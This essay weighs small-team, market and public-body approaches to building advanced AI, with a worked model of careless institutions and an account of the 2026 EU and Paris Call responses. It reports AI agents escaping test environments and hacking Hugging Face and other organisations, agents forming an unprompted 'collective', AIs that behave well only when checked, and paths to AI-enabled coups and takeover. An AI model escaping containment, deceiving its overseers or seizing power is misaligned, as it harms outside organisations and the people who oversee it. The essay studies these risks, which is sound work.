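Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is content for AI companies to keep some secrets, as long as there are many companies and they answer to customers and courts. In this different alternative to the small team, buyers, insurers and judges would do much of the deciding.

In a 2008 post called "Friendly Projects vs. Products", Hanson separated two worries about AI. People may fear the project, because whoever wins a race to build AI could treat the losers badly, or the product, because the AI could rebel against its makers.

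To address the first worry, Hanson borrowed an idea from the board game Imperial, in which the players are bankers who lend to warring nations. A banker whose nation is threatened can either fight or buy control of the attacker. Rival AI projects could similarly buy shares in each other, so that each would gain something if another won. Hanson thought makers already have fairly strong reasons to prevent their products from rebelling. He expected trouble mainly from the most overconfident project leaders, who would wrongly believe they controlled their creations. He suggested that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might produce a consensus that such leaders would believe.

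Hanson set out the rest of his alternative in a debate with Yudkowsky that autumn, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He imagined a large community of developers who serve real customers, mostly use the same standards and build on shared content. The law would treat their AIs a bit like pit bulls, which a neighbour may keep only if able to pay for the injuries they might cause, perhaps through insurance. An insurer that feared a huge claim would demand tests and slow the developer down.

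Hanson also had a historical reason to doubt that one team could get far ahead of everyone else. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people had them. It then lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that building a powerful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Hanson had overlooked how quickly an AI could use its improvements to improve itself further.

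Yudkowsky's main reply to the market proposal was that even if no AI got far ahead of the other AIs, all of them together could get far ahead of people. They would then find it easy and profitable to cut slow, defenceless humans out of the system. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing humans would put those rights at risk.

He developed this on his blog, Overcoming Bias, by asking how a person would choose a country to retire to. A sensible retiree would look for low prices, good company and little danger of robbery, rather than study how the inhabitants answered a survey of values. He argued that people should choose their future robots the same way, and care more about shared law than about shared values.

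Hanson is right that laws produce much of the good behavior that people tend to credit to good character. But legal systems have often protected property among their members while denying it to slaves or conquered peoples. To keep that protection, humans would need to remain members, and Hanson's retiree has only savings to offer.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson called the future he expected "lawful capitalism". Many organisations would supply AIs, and competition and liability would push them to make the AIs behave. He wrote that when an AI misbehaves, the harm falls mostly on its makers and their customers, so they have good reason to test it. He would extend liability, and perhaps require insurance, where outsiders could suffer more.

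The incident of July 2026 fell under that exception, because OpenAI's agents hacked companies outside OpenAI. For harm on that scale, courts and insurers could plausibly do what Hanson wants. They are much less useful against a catastrophe, because no company can pay for millions of deaths. Once the damage exceeds what the company and its insurer own, the threat of having to pay stops growing. Hanson recognized part of this problem in 2008, when he allowed that extremely destructive creations might justify wider regulation.

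### A tool in many hands

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, defends a broad distribution of AI mainly for the sake of freedom. His essay *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026) discusses a possibility that Amodei raised, with a good deal of uncertainty, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is an economy where AI systems decide how to distribute resources to people. Barak thinks such an AI would be like a parent who provides for its children and chooses when to reward them, which is close to a benevolent dictator.

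Barak prefers the ideal of the Californian hobbyists whom the same poem inspired in the 1970s. Computers were then large, expensive machines that many on the left associated with the military. The hobbyists wanted small, cheap ones that ordinary people could use for their own purposes, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak wants AI to be a tool in many people's hands too, with nobody holding a monopoly on intelligence, including the AI itself, however good its character. He compares this to American government, which he thinks has lasted because of checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints.

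The history supports Barak's case less than it might seem to. Personal computers spread power because they became cheap, but he accepts that the most capable AI is instead moving into ever larger data centres. If a few companies own them, a billion people may use AI without controlling it. Barak replies that the size of the machines does not determine who benefits, and that people and legislators can still choose. He doesn't say which laws or institutions would let them do so.

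Barak is more open than most about the downsides. He says that the risks of AI are real, but that governments have often used real threats to take away freedoms. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy years, but he thinks they did not justify the loss of liberty. He would invest in safeguards and judge them by evidence, without aiming for perfect safety. Someone could agree with all of this and still believe that a closed team would be less likely to cause an accident.

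Barak wrote the essay after a conversation with Altman about AGI, and says the views are his own. OpenAI would benefit if people came to see AI as a tool that everyone should have, but it would benefit more from a monopoly, which Barak opposes.

### When the wrong people have a copy

The main objection to openness is that malicious or careless people can copy whatever is open. Goertzel and Pitt took this seriously and mentioned terrorists who might turn a public AGI project into something terribly destructive. They replied that the many terrorist groups had made little use of the plentiful knowledge about dangerous technologies that was already public in 2012. They argued that people who join such groups tend not to be able to turn published research into working systems. They added that nobody could estimate how much protection this gave.

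Goertzel and Pitt's argument that a shortage of skilled people would hinder terrorists from using an open AGI design is weaker now than in 2012. A terrorist group with such a design would then still have needed engineers to make it work. With open weights, a company has already done the engineering, and the group only has to run the finished model. The model can also supply some of the skills the group lacks, such as programming, so a capable AI lowers this barrier more than any other.

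The models that anyone can download are also only some months behind the best, and more than four months have passed since the OpenAI agents' hacking. This doesn't mean that anyone can now repeat the incident with a downloaded model, because a general score doesn't measure hacking ability and OpenAI may have been using unreleased models. But if the lag stays about the same, then before the end of next year anyone will be able to download a model that can do most of what a public frontier model can do this winter, and use it without supervision.

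Some of the protection against misuse remains, because a model can explain a laboratory procedure but can't provide the laboratory or the patience to repeat a failed experiment many times. Few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and even fewer can work together for long without someone informing on them. These barriers are probably lower for computer crime than for weapons, since attacking a computer network takes hardly any materials.

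Goertzel seems less reassured than he was. In his 2026 essay, he imagines a group of terrorists and scientists with an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the open network's. They use it to design a disease, wait in a bunker for a month while most of humanity dies, and then come out to take over. He argues that secrecy would not reliably stop them either, because of spies and reverse engineering, and he does not repeat the argument that such people lack the skills. He makes exceptions for a world under total surveillance and for AGI that will always need enormous facilities. The second exception may be less extreme than he thinks, because the facilities only have to stay necessary for long enough to prepare a defence.

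The sociological answer does not address careless people. A shortage of skill keeps some terrorists away from advanced AI, but skilled engineers are the most able to run and change an open system, and many of them are optimists. Goertzel told Shapira about OmegaClaw, an agent from his own group that rewrites parts of its own code. At first it tested the changes on itself while it was running. The developers later had it test them on a clone, so that a bad change wouldn't disable the running agent. This trial and error was reasonable because OmegaClaw is a prototype and the stakes were low. But the code is public, and people who download a more powerful successor may also want to learn by trial and error.

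### If there is one simple trick

In 2016 Goertzel argued that the risk of a malicious group copying an AGI should be weighed against two others: that a well-meaning group's AGI goes wrong anyway, and that the group in control has narrow aims such as profit or national security. He accepted that openness makes malicious copying more likely. But he strongly suspected that an open community would build a more robust and beneficial system, in which case secrecy would increase the other two risks, especially that of narrow aims. A secret military AGI could also set off an arms race.

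This comparison depends heavily on his suspicion about quality, which he supported with the example of Linux and some general reasoning. If open and closed projects produced equally good systems, openness would still add the danger from nasty groups, and it would be much less clear what danger it removed.

Goertzel also credited Hibbard with pointing out how closely the choice between openness and secrecy depends on what kind of design will work. He granted that if AGI needs only a fairly small and simple design, so that anyone who "knows the trick" can do dramatically better than everyone before, it is reasonable to keep the trick secret, provided that one trusts the group that has it. But he expected AGI to be a complicated system of many parts, assembled over years. He thought knowledge of such a system would leak out of any company as employees came and went, and that a large community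 would have a lot to add to it.

Hanson had similarly thought that his disagreement with Yudkowsky was mainly about how many powerful insights into AI design remain to be found, and how fast one project could find them. He calculated that even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it only about a million times better, which he considered nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world.

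Hyperon could test Goertzel's concession. He hopes it will outperform the big companies' models in important ways without needing their data centres. If a modest group could download it and overtake companies that had spent billions, his reason for secrecy would apply. He would say that Hyperon has too many interacting parts to count as a simple trick, but in that case its complexity would not make the release any safer.

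## Whether institutions never selected for safety can be trusted

People who favour a broad process often point to institutions that already work. Hanson relies on courts and insurers, and Goertzel on the kind of community that built Linux. Markets, scientific communities and bodies of law are emergent institutions, which grew through competition and habit more than by design. They have done well in many ways, but their record may be a poor guide to how they would handle a technology whose worst failure can happen only once.

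The argument for doubting them goes like this:

1. Markets, states and research communities persist because they grow, earn and win.
2. Competition preserves a trait only if the trait affects which of them persist.
3. Safety against a catastrophe that happens once and leaves no survivors has never affected this, because no such catastrophe has happened.
4. Their past success is therefore weak evidence that they will build safe AI.

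On this view, markets and states have not undergone selection for safety, a process in which unsafe arrangements fail and are replaced, so that those that remain tend to be safe. They might still build safe AI, perhaps because the problem turns out to be easy or because people change the rules in time. But the fact that things have gone well so far is not enough reason to trust them to do it.

Competition can even spread an arrangement that is bad for the people living under it. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they outnumbered them when the two groups fought over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have rejected the change if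 given the choice. The spread of farming therefore showed little more than that farmers were good at taking and holding land.

### A century of careless growth

Suppose an industry has many institutions, half of them careful and half careless. The careless ones save money on testing and grow 1 percentage point faster per year, but each has a 0.1% chance every year of ruining itself.

After a century of extra growth, a surviving careless institution is about 2.70 times as large as a careful one (1.01^100). About 90.5% of the careless institutions have survived (0.999^100). The careless group is therefore 2.45 times as large as the careful group and holds about 71% of the industry, even though carelessness has ruined nearly a tenth of its institutions.

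In this model, the careless group gains ground whenever its extra growth is larger than its average yearly loss from accidents. The result therefore depends heavily on what kind of accident it is:

| What a careless institution risks each year | Careless share after 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of ruining itself | 71% |
| 1% chance of ruining itself | 50% |
| 2% chance of ruining itself | 26% |
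| 5% chance of an accident that costs it a fifth of its size | 50% |
| The same accident, if outsiders trace only one in ten to the culprit | 71% |
| 0.1% chance across the whole industry of an accident that ruins everyone | 73%, if anyone is left |

Losing a fifth of its size harms an institution much less than ruin does, but in the table the smaller loss does more to discourage carelessness because it happens fifty times as often. Most of that effect disappears if outsiders can rarely tell who caused the accident.

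The argument is about the last row. A catastrophe that destroys careful and careless institutions alike does not reduce the careless share, so only the careless institutions' faster growth affects that share. The chance that nobody survives the century is nearly 10%, but any historians alive at the end will find a hundred years without a catastrophe, just as they would have if the risk had been zero.

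Selection is also slow. If carelessness carries a 2% chance of ruin each year, it is a losing strategy, but the careless group would still hold 47% of the industry after eleven years, about as long as OpenAI has existed.

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either figure for AI developers. The model also leaves out that rivals may push each other to cut more corners, which would make matters worse. But it also omits that institutions copy each other, customers become wary, and governments write new rules after a bad accident. These responses can happen much faster than careless institutions fail, and most replies to the argument depend on this.

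### Why institutions have served people so far

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024), a scientist who once worked on AI, observes that over the past four centuries technology has greatly increased what one person can do, for good and ill, yet people have become much safer from each other. A common explanation is that cooperation, empathy and institutions improved faster than the dangers grew. Nielsen calls the safety that present institutions supply one of the glories of our civilisation.

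He still worries about what he calls "recipes for ruin", instructions cheap and simple enough for an ordinary small group to use them to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects people to find some eventually and AI to speed up the search. He also thinks markets will not supply some kinds of safety and are likely to work against others. If he is right, the good record comes entirely from a period when nobody had such a recipe, and it would be a mistake to assume it will continue once somebody does.

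*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why the record might not last. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting products. But the paper argues that the influence people have simply by being necessary is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

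Their most detailed example is the economy. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, most income no longer goes to workers. They then have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. Similarly, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens.

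This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. A company that insists on human oversight of each decision will lose business to one that doesn't. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

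This story involves no single catastrophe, so it differs from the last row of the table, but it does support the second premise. Competition may have preserved institutions that look after people because looking after people gave them an advantage, and it may stop preserving them when that advantage disappears.

The link between being useful and being well treated is probably weaker than this suggests. Norway earns a great deal from oil, an industry that needs few workers for the money it brings in, and Norwegians have kept their elections and their welfare state. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and Norwegians still do most of the country's other work. Good institutions can apparently survive when a country needs its people somewhat less, but nobody knows whether they could survive if people weren't needed at all.

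In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea of selection to the AI systems themselves. Evolution by natural selection needs variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how quickly the variants spread. Hendrycks thought AI would meet all three conditions, and that competition between companies and between armies would favour systems that deceive people, gather power and are hard to switch off. For example, an AI that is willing to break the law when it expects not to get caught has more options than one that never breaks it, and will generally get better results for its owner.

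This was mostly a forecast about agents that didn't exist yet. Now that developers have built some, the process looks more like breeding than natural selection, because people decide which versions to keep. That is somewhat reassuring, as breeders have made dogs much tamer than wolves. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe, so a developer who removes every fault found in testing will still be left with the faults that testing missed.

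### Institutions that learned from disaster

Safety failures have shaped some institutions, and commercial aviation is the best example. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. By this measure, flying became about 39 times safer.

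Accident investigation did much to make flying safer. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other. British investigators put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate thousands of flights, until the metal split. They published their findings, which rival manufacturers could use in their own designs. Investigators still recover the wreckage and flight recorders after a crash, work out the causes and publish them, and regulators can then order changes to every aircraft of the same type.

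Selection in the strict sense played a fairly small part in making airlines safer. Airlines occasionally failed after a crash, but most of the improvement came from airlines that survived and changed how they flew. The second premise therefore leaves out an important way for an institution to acquire a trait. People can understand a failure and change the institution, even if no institution goes bankrupt for lacking the trait.

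Institutions do not always learn quickly, even in aviation. After a new flight control system brought down a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018, regulators let the type keep flying. They grounded it only after a second crash less than five months later, which brought the death toll to 346.

People deliberately chose the form of other institutions. Assadi mentions political constitutions, some of which have lasted without obviously being the most competitive arrangement. Assadi also argues that technology now changes too fast for competition to sort institutions thoroughly, because conditions have changed by the time an institution has proved itself. Many modern institutions exist because people chose or copied them, which weakens the first premise. But this gives little more reason to trust institutions' record, since conditions that change too fast for uncompetitive institutions to be weeded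 out also change too fast for unsafe ones to be.

Unlike competition, people who design an institution can prepare it for a disaster that has never happened. But they still have to protect it from rivals who don't prepare. Assadi lists three things that could relieve this competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. Someone also has to judge the design without a track record, which is the difficulty Dai raised about small teams.

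### A CERN for AI

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory that governments fund jointly. It would pool resources, operate transparently, develop AI for global and civilian uses, and eventually become the leading developer. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a related blueprint, written by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several European institutes, for countries to share computing infrastructure, data and talent. The Forum justified it by the need to preserve states' sovereignty, economic competitiveness and security. Sovereignty and competitiveness are close to what states already compete for, so a project with those aims would not automatically put caution first.

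A commenter on Dai's 2025 essay, partly playing devil's advocate, predicted that a CERN-like project would keep the faults of a small team. The commenter granted that its process would be more ethical but expected the outcome to be no better than if MIRI had built the AI in 2010, and probably much worse. Dai had raised several objections to MIRI's plan, including its home-made ethics, overlooked dangers, the power of key staff and the lack of consent. The commenter argued that these would apply to the CERN-like project too, and that if it waited for the whole world to agree, someone else would build the AI first.

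The point about key staff is hard to dispute, because somebody has to run the system. The point about overlooked dangers is less convincing, because outsiders could inspect the laboratory Brundage has in mind, while MIRI's plan required secrecy. The commenter also gave little reason to expect a much worse result. A council of governments might be slow and political, but it could refuse permission for a dangerous step, which nobody outside MIRI could have done.

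CERN's history is little help in judging whether such an institution could be trusted with advanced AI. When people feared that its new collider might create something that would destroy the Earth, physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying it. This was a good answer because nobody had to trust CERN to accept it. There is no similar natural evidence about advanced AI, so outsiders would have to rely much more on the people in charge and on whoever checks their work.

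### Whether there is time to correct mistakes

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues more generally that institutions don't have to get AI right in advance, because it will spread slowly enough for them to notice problems and fix them. The essay compares AI to electricity, which hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. It predicts that AI will also take decades to spread, even if researchers invent new methods very quickly.

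It argues that AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. In about 50 applications that predict people's future behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime, most users still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than twenty years because they could expand road tests only as fast as safety allowed.

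Its best example of correction is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. New curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast. Everyone had seen the crash, prices mostly recovered the same day, and regulators had time to work out a response.

A lot depends on another claim in the essay, that AI's risks come mainly from deployment and much less from development. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 count against this, because the harm reached outsiders before any customer had adopted the AI involved. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, OpenAI's agents were in an isolated test environment when they exploited an unknown flaw in internal software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company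 that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude got into the systems of three organisations after a testing partner mistakenly gave it real internet access.

Slow adoption still limits many kinds of harm, since a medical tool can't misdiagnose patients in a hospital that hasn't bought it. But it gives nobody extra time to deal with a system that escapes its developer's laboratory. The essay also rejects the idea that AI might improve very suddenly, which is when there would be the least time for correction.

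### Which AI failures can people learn from?

Aviation and stock markets became safer because their failures were frequent enough to reveal a pattern, visible enough to investigate, and survivable. Some AI failures share these traits. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because the developers had not expected people to talk to it for so long. Users noticed almost at once, and the consequences were minor.

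Other failures are frequent and survivable but hard to see. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases. One of the clues the tool used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was predicting sepsis partly from the treatment for sepsis. People discovered the problem only by comparing the tool's predictions with what happened to real patients.

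The escapes from test environments may be the most useful failures so far. They happened at several developers, nobody died, and the public found out, though sometimes after a delay. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for digital technology, mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations.

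Lessons from small failures help with large ones only if the two share causes. Airlines study near misses because these often have the same causes as crashes. The escapes could be near misses in this sense. If an agent that gets around a restriction to finish its task is doing on a small scale what a more capable agent would do on a large one, developers have had a very good warning with little harm done.

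The failures that worry people most would give institutions little chance to learn. A system that behaves well whenever somebody is checking gives no warning. An engineered pandemic would be visible, but too few people might survive it for the lesson to be worth much. Gradual disempowerment might never produce an event to investigate, because each step would look like an ordinary business decision.

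Visibility can also distort what people learn. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. A reactor accident makes news around the world, whereas air pollution kills people a few at a time. Institutions could similarly become very strict about chatbots that say shocking things and pay little attention to slower or better hidden dangers.

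### Small teams and the same test

The same argument applies to small teams. None has built advanced AI, so there is no record of failures to learn from. The people leading frontier projects were also selected for persuading investors and talented recruits that they would succeed, which favors ambition and confidence. A founder who warned investors that the company might abandon its product over a safety doubt would probably have raised less money.

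Stopping also removes a team from the competition. MIRI gave up the idea of building AI, and the companies now at the frontier kept going. Each time a cautious group quits, the remaining builders become a little less cautious on average. Shulman wanted a team that could stop, but the longer development goes on, the less likely such a team is to still be among the builders.

Defenders of a small team could fairly answer that they trust the team because its members understand the danger, not because of its record. Defenders of a well-designed public body could say the same. The argument from selection is a reason not to trust any builder on reputation, so it doesn't favour twenty people working in private over a market or a government.

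A small team might learn faster from the failures it sees, since few people have to agree on a change. But a closed team sees mainly its own failures, and if it keeps them secret, nobody else can learn from them.

### How governments responded in 2026

The incidents of 2026 were failures that governments could see and survive, so they are a reasonable test of how well public institutions learn. G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents at their June summit, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that their final texts didn't mention the Hiroshima AI Process, whose reporting framework G7 digital ministers had updated only in May.

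The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. The EU can fine a company that fails to do so up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and received their replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the formal investigation of OpenAI's July incident will begin five or six months after the company disclosed it.

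Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened. Some say it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the law applies only after harm has spread beyond the test environment, which lets regulators punish a break-in and learn from it but would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

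The fine may also be less of a deterrent than it sounds. In the worked example, carelessness added 1 percentage point of growth a year. At that rate, a company would make up a one-off loss of 3% in about three years. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which would be a much more serious threat to a company that earns a lot there.

On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, together with the heads of ten companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face among them, so OpenAI signed the same text as the company its agents had hacked.

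ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives a fairly full account of the promises. The signatories will create a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive results in a shared collection, and warn each other sooner about serious incidents. Developers will let qualified independent experts examine their systems and add ways to interrupt them. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

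Most of these promises would make failures more visible, which is a sensible response to the summer. But they set no common limit on risk, such as an ability that no developer may give a system or a chance of disaster that no developer may accept. Reports and warnings are useful after a failure that people survive, but governments would have to agree on a limit beforehand to guard against one that nobody would survive.

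The Call is also voluntary. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The European Union, which has the power to impose fines, was not on the reported list of participants either (dpa-AFX, *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, director of a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the text but expected it to fail without regulators to follow up, because voluntary standards had failed before (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

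The appeal *red lines* asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Less than four weeks before that deadline, the Paris Call provides neither limits nor enforcement.

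## The case that concentrated development is itself a danger

Suppose a small group builds advanced AI that does exactly what its owners ask. Everyone else then depends on what the owners choose to ask for. Some people think this would be unsafe even if the owners were unusually decent, because they would no longer need other people's help, and that need has limited powerful people throughout history.

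### How refusal limits power

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to occupy the ministries, officials to keep paying salaries and engineers to keep the electricity on, and any of these people can refuse. In March 1920, rebellious troops took Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and workers went on a general strike. He gave up after four days. In August 1991, KGB special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

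This check often fails. Many coups succeed, and dictators have found enough willing or frightened helpers to stay in power for decades. A soldier who expects all the others to obey has good reason to obey too. But even a dictator has to keep the helpers reasonably content, and usually has to worry about which of them might change sides.

A large plot is also hard to hide. Suppose each person who has to know has a 1% chance of exposing it. With ten people, it stays secret about 90% of the time (0.99^10). With a hundred, it stays secret 37% of the time, and with a thousand, about once in 23,000 attempts. Real plotters do better because they pick people they trust and frighten the rest, but they would still gain a great deal from needing ten people instead of a thousand.

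AI labour could let a small group exercise power without the cooperation of many other people. If AI systems can do the work of analysts, programmers and administrators, and later control enough armed drones to do the work of soldiers, whoever controls the systems no longer has to persuade those people to cooperate. They also lose bargaining power, because threatening to stop work has little effect when nobody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues described people losing this leverage gradually, without anyone planning it, but a small group could also exploit the change deliberately.

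Forethought's 2025 study *AI-enabled coups* describes three ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that other people, including armies, later rely on. Or a small group could keep for itself a system much better at strategy, hacking or weapons design than anything its opponents have.

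A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI a great deal. They would be giving it the means to seize a country, and they couldn't easily have humans watching over it at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then take power for itself much more easily. A project that guards against coups may therefore also reduce the risk of losing control of the AI, although people often discuss the two risks as a tradeoff.

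### One person and a thousand agents

The best evidence that AI can replace large numbers of helpers comes from peaceful projects, since nobody has yet used AI to take over a government. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Checking a proof by computer requires writing out every step, however trivial, in a language such as Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a community effort to do this since 2024. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had a five-year grant for it.

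Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents finished the formalization in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean. Their mathematical guidance came from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, who occasionally gave instructions, such as to get a particular theorem done soon.

Anthropic later repeated the task in 28.7 hours with 1,000 agents and almost no human involvement. According to iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), one agent led the other 999 and spent the first ten minutes building a shared database to assign work. The lead agent eventually put about 750 of them on the hardest part, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* describes a similar experiment in which one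 engineer asked for a prototype operating system and more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed it in eight days.

In 2026 one person was enough to direct each of these projects. Each would normally have needed a team of specialists, any of whom could have asked what the work was for, told a friend about it or quit.

Mathematics is an unusually easy case, though. Lean can immediately check whether a step in a proof is valid, but no program can check whether a province will resist a coup. The agents also needed earlier human work, since the first team followed a published version of Wiles's proof and built on a large library written by mathematicians. Early attempts failed when the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. None of the work was physical, whereas a coup still requires people or machines to hold buildings against those trying to retake them.

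Large teams of AI agents are not always obedient. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July organised themselves into teams without anyone prompting them, and called themselves a "collective". A would-be dictator's AI workforce might also act together against its owner.

### One Western project or several

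Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's Forethought note tentatively opposes merging all the Western AGI projects into one, and considers how a merger would change these risks. The merged project would have more resources than any of the original projects, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. For example, if someone trained a secret loyalty into the system, no rival company's engineers would be in a position to notice.

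Competition also pushes companies to sell powerful systems, because customers can go elsewhere. A monopolist can keep its best system to itself, which widens the gap between what its staff and everyone else can do. Competition does not remove this gap completely. For example, Anthropic gives only a limited number of organisations access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which is almost identical to Fable 5.2 but has fewer restrictions on work in cybersecurity and biology. Its safety reason for this is sensible, but a group planning to misuse such a system could give the same reason.

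Third, Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to become so entangled with the US government that neither could do much to check the other. The president can work closely with one project but hardly with five.

Hadshar and Davidson are less sure about information security. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and intelligence agencies could give it more help. But some vulnerabilities increase with the number of employees and buildings, so a very big project might have more of them than several smaller ones combined. It would also be a much more attractive target, and spies might start attacking earlier, before its defences were ready. They think the model would be harder to steal, but that more capable thieves would try. If they are right, merging projects would do more to keep the technology from minor thieves than from China.

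The US government could instead protect several projects, or require them to protect themselves. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to be able and willing to do so. The escapes of 2026 cast slight doubt on this, since companies that struggle to contain their own systems may also struggle to prevent theft.

They tentatively oppose a merger because it would concentrate power. They doubt that checks and balances written at the start would hold once the project became enormously powerful. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but they think regulation could ease it without one. They are very unsure, though, and expect how well either arrangement is run to matter more than which one is chosen.

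The verdict depends partly on the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which both put below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept their whole argument about power and still prefer one project, if having only one made a pause even slightly more likely. They also say what would change their minds, such as learning that governments can properly secure only one project, or seeing a convincing design for a single project that shares its services and resists coups.

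A project has a decisive strategic advantage when it is far enough ahead to take control from everyone else. To keep any one of several projects from gaining that advantage, Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best. The leader might also have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with ten times less effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) than its best. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, competitors could always buy a model about a year behind. That might be close enough to prevent a takeover, though a year is a long time if AI is speeding up its own development.

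Concentrated development also faces a moral objection that applies even if no one abuses the power it creates. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but still lives at the master's mercy. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom means not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power, even if they never use it. A project that could overrule every country would take this freedom away from nearly everyone. By contrast, people can still refuse someone who gains influence by persuading them or selling them things.

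Power may also change the people who have it. Most people behave fairly well partly because others can criticise them, stop working with them or vote them out. Someone who needs nobody can ignore these pressures, and an organisation that seems likely to gain so much power will attract people who want it. Those who make this argument have sometimes deliberately left out the benefits of concentrated development, since anyone thinking of starting such a project will see them anyway. One benefit is that a single developer does not have to get a dozen others to agree on a high standard of safety.

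### A handful of people reading the warnings

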